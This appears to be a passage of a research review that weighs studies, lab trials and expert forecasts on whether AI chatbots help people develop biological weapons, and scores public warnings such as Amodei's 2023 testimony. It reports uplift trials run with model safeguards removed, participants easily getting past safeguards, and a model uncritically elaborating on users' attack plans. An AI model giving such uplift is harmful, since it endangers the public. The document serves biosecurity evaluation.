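Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls if individual scores vary widely or the researchers set a stricter standard for significance.

In each group, OpenAI compared 25 people with 25 others. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an illustrative figure), the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, would be 1.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.42 points. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the difference would have to exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.70 points, to be statistically significant.

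| True gain | Power at the 5% level | Power at the 0.1% level | People needed on each side for 80% power at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 points | 67% | 15% | About 36 |
| 0.25 points | 15% | Under 1% | About 445 |

If GPT-4 really raised students' scores by a quarter of a point, a study of this size would miss the effect about 85% of the time. The null result for students is therefore very weak evidence against small gains.

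The column for the 0.1% level shows how correcting for many comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. A researcher who runs 50 tests at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms even if there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so each result would have to be significant at the 0.1% level. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

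OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else and made no correction for multiple comparisons. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this was the test OpenAI should have run. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study was meant to answer one obvious question. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that without the correction, the same data would have counted as evidence that the chatbot could help an attacker.

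Marcus is right about the main test and that a lack of significance does not prove a lack of effect. Two of his other arguments are weaker. He compares the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised every average. He also notes that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 did well on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor about 17% of the time. On balance, an unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped experts a little with written work.

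### Stronger models on written and computer-based tasks

RAND published a much more pessimistic assessment the following year. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) wrote that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They argued from examples of what newer models could do and did not repeat the 2023 exercise, so their paper does not refute the earlier result. But by 2025, "RAND found no uplift" was a poor summary of RAND's research.

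Anthropic avoided the problem of refusals by running trials with Claude's safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 showed notable uplift, according to a later review by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. The Opus 4 trial was part of the evidence that led Anthropic to switch on ASL-3 as a precaution.

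In later trials, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. The graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic reported these averages in April 2026:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
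|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet. That is a clear change from January 2024, although the control group had six people. The averages are also rough. The Opus 4.6 group made more critical errors than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

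No participant wrote a protocol that would have worked, because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as notable. Better protocols still matter, since they leave fewer errors for a skilled person to find and correct.

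In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. External experts found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged the results similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This was an overall judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference between two groups.

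The best evidence about beginners doing computer-based work comes from the Scale AI and SecureBio study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use several leading AI models from early and mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4. The other group had only the internet.

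Novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The reported "4.16 × more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares about one right answer for every 19 wrong ones with about one for every five. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in virology experiments, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts who had no models. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three test sets with expert scores. These results do not make the novices experts, because the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a novice could score well by copying the model's answer. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may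 have lowered their scores.

Novices did not benefit from models on one long virology task. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference well within chance. Everyone had received the paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of a model. If they are right, uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has, and an attacker who has found the right paper may gain less from a chatbot than one who has not.

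Safeguards did little to slow the participants. About 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, whereas refusals had been a constant nuisance to RAND's teams using LLM A. The two studies used different tasks and different models, so they can't show whether safeguards had weakened.

### From the computer to the laboratory

A good answer from an AI model is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested, on a very small scale, whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with o1.

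On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, against one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to ChatGPT about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues reported that four people with ChatGPT and three without it succeeded within two attempts, but their description of the second attempts accounts for only two successes without it. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups. The researchers presented the study as a pilot, and it is too small to support a conclusion in either direction.

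While preparing the study, the researchers found a problem that a written test would miss. A version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They solved this by switching to o1, but some participants found its answers too long.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most important null result so far. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. Active Site gave 77 of them access to chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally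 block dangerous content. Everyone first received four hours of training in using chatbots.

From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out how to complete five tasks without a teacher or written instructions. Three of these tasks formed the core of the trial and represented the main stages of producing a virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

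Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with chatbots (5.2% of their group) and five without (6.6%). There was no sign that chatbots helped people finish (p = 0.759).

Chatbots may have helped with individual tasks, since the group with chatbots had higher success rates on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But growing cells was one of four secondary tasks, and a Bonferroni correction for those four would raise the latter p-value to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If OpenAI was right to correct its results in 2024, this result should be corrected in the same way.

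The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of one task. These 21 results are far from independent, because the steps followed one another and the same people went through them. A statistical model that accounted for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people progress.

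The trial had much less statistical power than its designers intended. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters also expected far more people to finish than did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%, roughly one time in four.

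In an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper figure is arguably the trial's most useful finding for a policymaker, because it makes a tenfold increase in novices' ability very hard to believe for the chatbots of mid-2025 but leaves room for a doubling.

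In a comment published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors called the result a "mid-2025 snapshot" that had surprised many experts.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial started an argument about why the chatbots had helped so little. One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better models might make only a small difference. Another is that the chatbots gave them bad advice, in which case the null result could stop holding as soon as the advice improved.

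The participants' own opinions support the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Those with chatbots also thought less of them in the eighth week than in the second. People who used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But 40% of those who had chatbots never uploaded an image for analysis, so some of the shortfall may have come from how they used the models.

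*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that strongly supported the second explanation. The reanalysis covered a step that required no manual skill, in which participants chose the materials and method for one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials, the original paper had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right.

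The researchers therefore checked the participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the wrong method. These 31, out of the 48 who failed, would have failed however skilled they were. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This raises the apparent success rate of the practical work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

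The 41% may still be too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and many who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. The figures also cover only the group with chatbots, so they help explain why those people failed, but not why they did no better than the group without chatbots.

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. This is good evidence that part of the original obstacle is gone, but not yet that a novice with a 2026 model would finish more of the work, because correct advice at one step may only get people to the next step at which they fail.

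In late October, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for practical skill doesn't offer much protection. They said that "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They estimated that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills.

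Jia and colleagues point to the many thousands of students who learn laboratory work every year, but this evidence is less relevant than it seems, because most of those students have teachers and the people in the Active Site trial had none. The trial supports both sides. More than half of the group without chatbots succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge. Basic skill was therefore easier to acquire than many people assumed, but 94% of all participants still had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

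Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the most direct way to settle the argument. A larger sample would help, as would easier tasks or more time, because a trial in which almost everyone fails has little power to detect uplift, however good the models are. The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem because its control group found the procedure too easy.

### Which null results still hold

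| Null result | Where it still holds | Where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Large gains in planning are unlikely for research teams using the safeguarded chatbots of summer 2023 | Later models, or models without safeguards |
| OpenAI's experts, January 2024 | Hardly anywhere, since GPT-4 probably gave them a small gain | Later models, which have helped trained biologists more clearly |
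| OpenAI's students, January 2024 | Very large gains are unlikely with an ordinary GPT-4 that refused some requests | Small gains, or later models |
| Active Site, February 2026 | Large gains in laboratory work are unlikely for inexperienced people using the models of mid-2025 | A doubling of success, 2026 models, or trained biologists |

For written and computer-based work, the finding of "no uplift" is out of date. 2025 models helped novices a great deal on most tasks in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better protocols with Mythos Preview. The original studies may have been right about the models they tested, but it was a mistake to apply their results to later models. RAND and OpenAI did not do this, and both warned that future models might be more dangerous.

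Another finding from the RAND exercise, that no team produced a workable plan, has held up better. More than two years later, biologists with a far stronger model still could not write a complete protocol in 16 hours. This evidence supports scepticism about how easily a chatbot can replace expertise, but no longer supports the claim that chatbots make no difference.

The Active Site result remains the best evidence on physical work by beginners, but confidence in it should fall with each new generation of models. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may matter most, because both laboratory trials recruited people with little or no experience. Trained biologists can recognise bad advice and already have many of the practical skills that the novices lacked.

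## Expert forecasts about AI and biology compared with results

Most of the people who tried to predict the result of the Active Site trial expected chatbots to help novices in the laboratory far more than they did. Another group of experts had recently made the opposite mistake. They expected AI to take years to match the best virologists on a written test, but it took months. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both sets of forecasts.

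### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. A typical question describes a laboratory problem, often with a picture, and asks what caused it or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions, drawing on their own laboratory experience, an average of almost six years each. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

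The marking is stricter than in an ordinary multiple-choice exam because an answer scores only if it selects every true statement from a list and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would be right one time in 32, so a score of 20% can reflect a good deal of knowledge.

SecureBio set the human baseline by giving virologists only questions in areas they had named as their specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds results for some older models, which show that AI had been outscoring the typical virologist for over a year before anyone published a score.

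| Model | Released | Share of virologists it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94% |

The correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, so an expert with a sound minority opinion loses marks. SecureBio suspects that this favours language models, because they are trained on papers, forums and patents that reflect the consensus of the whole field. It also found a few questions on which models gave answers that consistently differed from the answer key, and it is unclear which were right. The test has since changed, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, so scores from 2025 and 2026 are not exactly comparable.

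### Expected after 2030, achieved by April 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included members of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had doctorates.

| Field | Entry |
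|---|---|
| Question, in summary | When AI would do better on the VCT than the best of five teams of virologists |
| Date | Some months before April 2025 |
| Deadline | None, since respondents named a date themselves |
| Forecast | After 2030 (median) |
| Level of evidence | Test score |
| Outcome | April 2025, with o3 |
| Verdict | Too slow |
| How it could be wrong | Respondents did not know how well the teams would score |

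The forecast was off by at least five years and eight months, the time from o3's release to the start of 2031, which is more than any reasonable margin would allow. The quarter rule gives a forecast made in early 2025 for 2031 a margin of about a year and a half, so the event would have had to happen in mid-2029 or later to count as on time.

Besides failing to foresee progress, the experts were partly wrong about the present, like the respondents who started from an outdated Cybench score. SecureBio had not yet published any VCT scores, so they could not look up how close the models already were. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that the researchers measured the human baseline after they had seen the forecasts, so respondents also had to guess the human score. Someone who imagined a top team scoring 80% would naturally have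 put the date much later than someone who imagined 40%.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that experts were underestimating current models. Its survey covered 13 capabilities, most of which the experts expected between 2030 and 2040. By July 2025, models had reached the VCT mark and could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another of the 13. The remaining 11 could still arrive on time or late, so the VCT result doesn't establish that the experts' biology forecasts were generally too late.

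### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results were available (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Respondents predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks, with and without chatbots.

| Group | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
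| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The medians for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. A full entry for the main forecast looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording as published | "the percentage of novices in each condition" able to complete the core tasks |
| Date | August 2025 or later, before the results were available |
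| Deadline | The end of the eight-week trial |
| Forecast | 27% with chatbots (median) |
| Level of evidence | Measured uplift |
| Outcome | 5.2% |
| Verdict | Too fast |
| How it could be wrong | One trial, in which only nine people finished |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the error. If the true success rate with chatbots had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The 12% forecast for the internet group is much easier to defend, because a true rate of 12% would produce a result as low as the actual one about 9% of the time.

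The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed without a chatbot. They expected chatbots to multiply the success rate by only 1.3. Applying that ratio to the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6% gives a forecast of about 9% for the chatbot group, compared with 13% using the superforecasters' ratio. The virologists look worse in percentage points, since they predicted a gain of ten points and the superforecasters eight.

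The table is only weak evidence that forecasting skill beats subject knowledge, and Parry and colleagues rightly draw no firm conclusion. None of their comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was between the virologists' forecasts for the chatbot group and everyone else's (p = 0.065). They also drew thousands of random samples from their own respondents, a method called bootstrapping, to test how stable the ranking of the groups was. Superforecasters came out lowest, then biosecurity experts, then virologists, in just over 75% of these samples.

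The 15 respondents who did best over 12 questions about the trial provide slightly better evidence. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If all three groups had been equally good, there would have been no virologists in the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. But all 12 questions were about one trial, so a single mistaken belief about novices could have made most of a virologist's answers less accurate.

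After learning the 2025 result, respondents forecast what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. They expected 7% of the chatbot group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those figures may well be too low, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the earlier models' advice. A repeat of the same size would be a crude check, because if the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce anything from 1% to 13%.

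### Why the errors went in opposite directions

A VCT score depends only on the model, while success in the laboratory also depends on whether a novice asks the right question, recognises a bad answer, and carries out a good one correctly, several times in a row. Only 12 of the 77 people in the chatbot group succeeded at the cloning task, so no more than 16% could have completed all three core tasks. Forecasters who slightly overestimated the chance of success at each step would have greatly overestimated the chance of completing them all.

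Experts also seem to have overestimated human performance in both cases. SecureBio had expected individual virologists to do better on its test than they did. If the survey respondents shared that belief, they would have overestimated the score AI had to reach and predicted too late a date for reaching it. In the second survey, virologists predicted that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how long it took to learn. That would explain the virologists' error better than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group but still expected chatbots to double its success rate.

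Answers from some of the virologists who contributed to the VCT suggest another reason. SecureBio asked them whether a model as good as they were at such questions would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model for work. People who expect large gains but don't use the models could easily underestimate what models can already do and overestimate how much they would help in the lab. These virologists were only some of the contributors and weren't in either survey, but their answers are consistent with both errors.

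The VCT result may also have raised the forecasts for the trial. SecureBio published o3's VCT score in April 2025, and the second survey took place in August or later. By then people following the subject had read that AI could beat virologists in their own specialities. AI Frontiers had argued that public access to such models would increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people would gain skills previously limited to a few hundred top virologists. That argument assumes that users acquire the skill a model shows on a test, and the trial found no sign of so large a transfer. Nobody has shown that the VCT result raised the forecasts, but the explanation is consistent with the METR comment, in which one of the trial's senior authors wrote that the trial's result implied a lower risk than most experts had inferred from tests of this kind.

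Scores are also easier to learn from. A developer can run the VCT on every new model, so an attentive forecaster can check predictions against results several times a year. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four leading models while it ran. A forecaster may therefore have only one or two laboratory results to learn from, about models that are already out of date.

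Test scores stop being informative once models outscore humans. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test tasks no longer distinguish between models, although the difficult ones still do. A forecast of when AI will pass a test can therefore be easy to check but reveal very little about danger by the time it resolves.

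### What the results did to estimates of epidemic risk

Both surveys also asked for the probability of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. No one can score those answers in the usual way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyberattack experts can check their judgement against decades of recorded breaches, but sophisticated modern biological attacks are too rare to have left a comparable record. A scorer can still check whether a group's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether they change when they should.

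In the first survey, the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a test in early 2026 would show AI matching the top team on the VCT. The superforecasters' median rose much less, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

The overall 0.3% already allowed for the possibility that AI would reach the mark. Suppose an expert thought there was a 5% chance of that by early 2026, and write *r* for the risk if it did not happen:

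0.3% = 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × *r*

This gives an *r* of about 0.24%. Nearly all of the 0.3% therefore reflected the risk if AI had not matched the virologists. Once o3 matched them, an expert who still accepted these estimates should have raised their forecast most of the way to 1.5%.

There is little sign that experts raised their estimates after the VCT result. In the second survey, months later, the median was again 0.3%, and three quarters of respondents gave 1% or less. The definition included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have pushed the estimates up.

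This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the second survey had a different sample and a larger share of superforecasters. But even the superforecasters in the first survey had raised their estimate to 0.7%, more than double the second group's. Some respondents to the second survey may have thought that new safeguards had cancelled the extra risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards by then, and the first group had expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert in that group put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. AI companies could provide only the first of those two measures.

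The most likely explanation is that the 1.5% was never a very firm estimate. The same experts gave a lower figure, 1.25%, for the influenza scenario, although a model that could do that would be far more dangerous than one that did well on a written test. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see why the influenza figure would be lower. Respondents had to estimate risks for 13 imagined capabilities, and many probably raised the risk several times over without working out how each capability would lead to an epidemic. Asking the original 68 people the same question again would show whether they had changed their minds.

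The trial had a smaller effect, and this time the researchers surveyed the same people again. Of the 65 who responded three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may explain some of the change.

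Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, and the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success roughly doubled this group's estimate, whereas good answers on a written test had multiplied the earlier experts' estimate by five. The later group's estimates are easier to defend because a laboratory trial is much closer to what they were worried about.

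### One forecaster's dated thresholds

Survey medians can hide the reasoning behind a forecast. In the second half of 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published median dates for four levels of biological capability and explained the reasoning behind them.

| Wording: AI can "support..." | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human experts in acquiring and deploying biological weapons" | Already true | OpenAI had stated that o3 could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat | Probably right |
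| "human novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons" | Late 2025 | Developers had taken precautions, but a trial of mid-2025 models found no significant uplift | Too fast on measured uplift, unsettled on declarations |
| "human experts in developing novel biological weapons" | Late 2026 | OpenAI rated its newest flagship High for biology, below Critical | Open, probably too fast |
| Novices developing novel weapons | Early 2028 | None yet | Not due |

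The second forecast is the most useful to score, because the forecaster equated its threshold with OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CBRN-3. Both companies had switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution before the post appeared. The forecaster knew this and still judged that models were a few months short of the threshold, so those announcements can't count as the outcome. One sign the forecaster proposed was AI helping 10% of non-experts make influenza virus. The nearest evidence is the Active Site trial, in which fewer than 10% of the chatbot group completed tasks that only modelled such work. Nobody has run a comparable trial on the models of late 2025, which could have done better.

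The forecaster had almost no biological evidence for the third threshold, so they used evidence from software instead. AI models had been completing longer and longer programming tasks, and if that trend continued, they would reliably complete eight-hour tasks by about December 2026. The forecaster used this date as a rough guide to when models could help experts with new biological research, but acknowledged that it was a very weak guide.

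So far, progress in software has not predicted the ratings in biology well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating for cybersecurity in September 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra was still below that level for biology in November. SecureBio found mixed changes in its biological abilities and no distinct jump over earlier models. The forecast has not failed yet, since a margin of a quarter of the time between the post and the end of 2026 gives a model until about April 2027 to reach the threshold.

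## Public warnings and reassurances about AI-assisted weapons

Public statements about AI and weapons are much vaguer than survey answers, and few include a date. The main exception is the testimony Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. It is also a good example of how people drop the hedges from a forecast when they repeat it.

### What Amodei wrote and what newspapers printed

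*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, which found that the models of 2023 could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces".

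This is a forecast about ability, with an unstated probability and a condition attached. It doesn't predict an attack.

Amodei called the extrapolation straightforward, but the growth rates he gave produce a wide range of results. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, the lowest rates give a 32-fold increase over two years, and the highest give an 8,000-fold increase over three. Neither figure measures how much better a model would be at biology. For that, Amodei relied on Anthropic's study, which he described only at a "very coarse level of detail".

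He went further when he spoke. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left the condition about guardrails out of his opening statement. He later told the senators that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than "a substantial risk". Near the end he advised them to "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

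The distortion began with the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who opened the hearing by telling the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers. Only Amodei's written testimony gave a timeline for those dangers, and it was two to three years.

The Washington Post's story, reprinted as IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, reported Amodei's fear that people could use AI to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons "in as little as two years". Further down, it gave the full range of two or three years but called the statement a prediction. The Washington Times (2023) opened with a warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" but later gave the "substantial risk" wording. Reuters was more careful and reported that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a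 biological weapon. Fox News quoted the key sentence from the opening statement. None of these reports included that sentence's mention of guardrails, which Amodei had left out when he read it aloud.

A reader who saw only the boldest versions would have remembered a forecast of bioweapons within two years.

### Scoring the written version

The table scores the written version at the end of its second and third years.

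| Level of evidence | 25 July 2025 | 25 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Passes: o3 had outscored most virologists in their own specialities | Passes |
| Measured uplift | Fails: novices with chatbots did no better in the laboratory | Fails: biologists using Mythos Preview still wrote no workable protocol |
| Developer's declaration | Passes: Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken precautions | Passes: Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers |
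| Recorded misuse | Fails: no publicly known attack in which AI filled the gaps | Fails, for the same reason |
| Harm at scale | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |

The test scores fit Amodei's wording fairly well. He worried about knowledge that people cannot find "on Google or in textbooks", and the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. But the test covers only troubleshooting, so the scores show that AI could supply some of the missing pieces, but not necessarily all of them.

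Amodei's forecast fails on measured uplift because of the word "all". The laboratory trial of mid-2025 used chatbots without their usual filters, so it tested roughly the situation he had described, and almost nobody finished. By 2026 models were clearly helping trained biologists with written work, but not enough to produce a workable protocol. The failure is not yet final. The rule used for other forecasts extends the deadline by a quarter of the forecast period, which adds nine months to Amodei's three years, so a model released by late April 2027 could still meet the forecast. Under the same rule, the newspaper version, with its two-year deadline, expired in January 2026.

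A company that activates safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous ability is admitting to a risk. Its decision therefore supports a claim of "substantial risk" better than a claim that the model has the ability. However, this evidence is weaker because Amodei runs one of the two companies that made these declarations.

The absence of known misuse is much stronger evidence against the newspaper version than against the written one, which was about what people would be able to do. The absence of a large-scale attack doesn't show whether Amodei was right, because his warning applied only if guardrails were inadequate, and both companies strengthened theirs before the two years were up.

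If the written forecast fails in April 2027, that will be only weak evidence about Amodei's judgement. Suppose he meant 30% by "substantial" and a sceptic would have said 5%. Failure would have a 70% chance if Amodei's figure was right and a 95% chance if the sceptic's was, so it would favour the sceptic by less than 1.4 to 1.

### Other warnings

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised the subject in the Senate four months earlier. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the challenges for which the United States was "currently unprepared", but gave no date. Matheny repeated the concern in April, in testimony that RAND summarised in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), so the two count as one warning. His warning and Amodei's were not fully independent, because Amodei cited the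 March testimony in support of his own.

Matheny warned of pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". Helping someone create one is harder than helping them reproduce a known virus, so the precautions of 2025 do not confirm his warning. In November 2026, OpenAI still rated its flagship model below Critical for biology.

Two computer scientists who testified alongside Amodei said the danger was already present. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, relied on two experiments. In one, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate, in under six hours, 40,000 molecules predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. In the other, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used chatbots for an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and learn how to obtain them.

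These experiments show that AI could produce alarming information, which is all Stuart Russell strictly claimed. Neither measured uplift, because neither had a comparison group working without AI. Making a weapon also requires much more than predicting toxicity.

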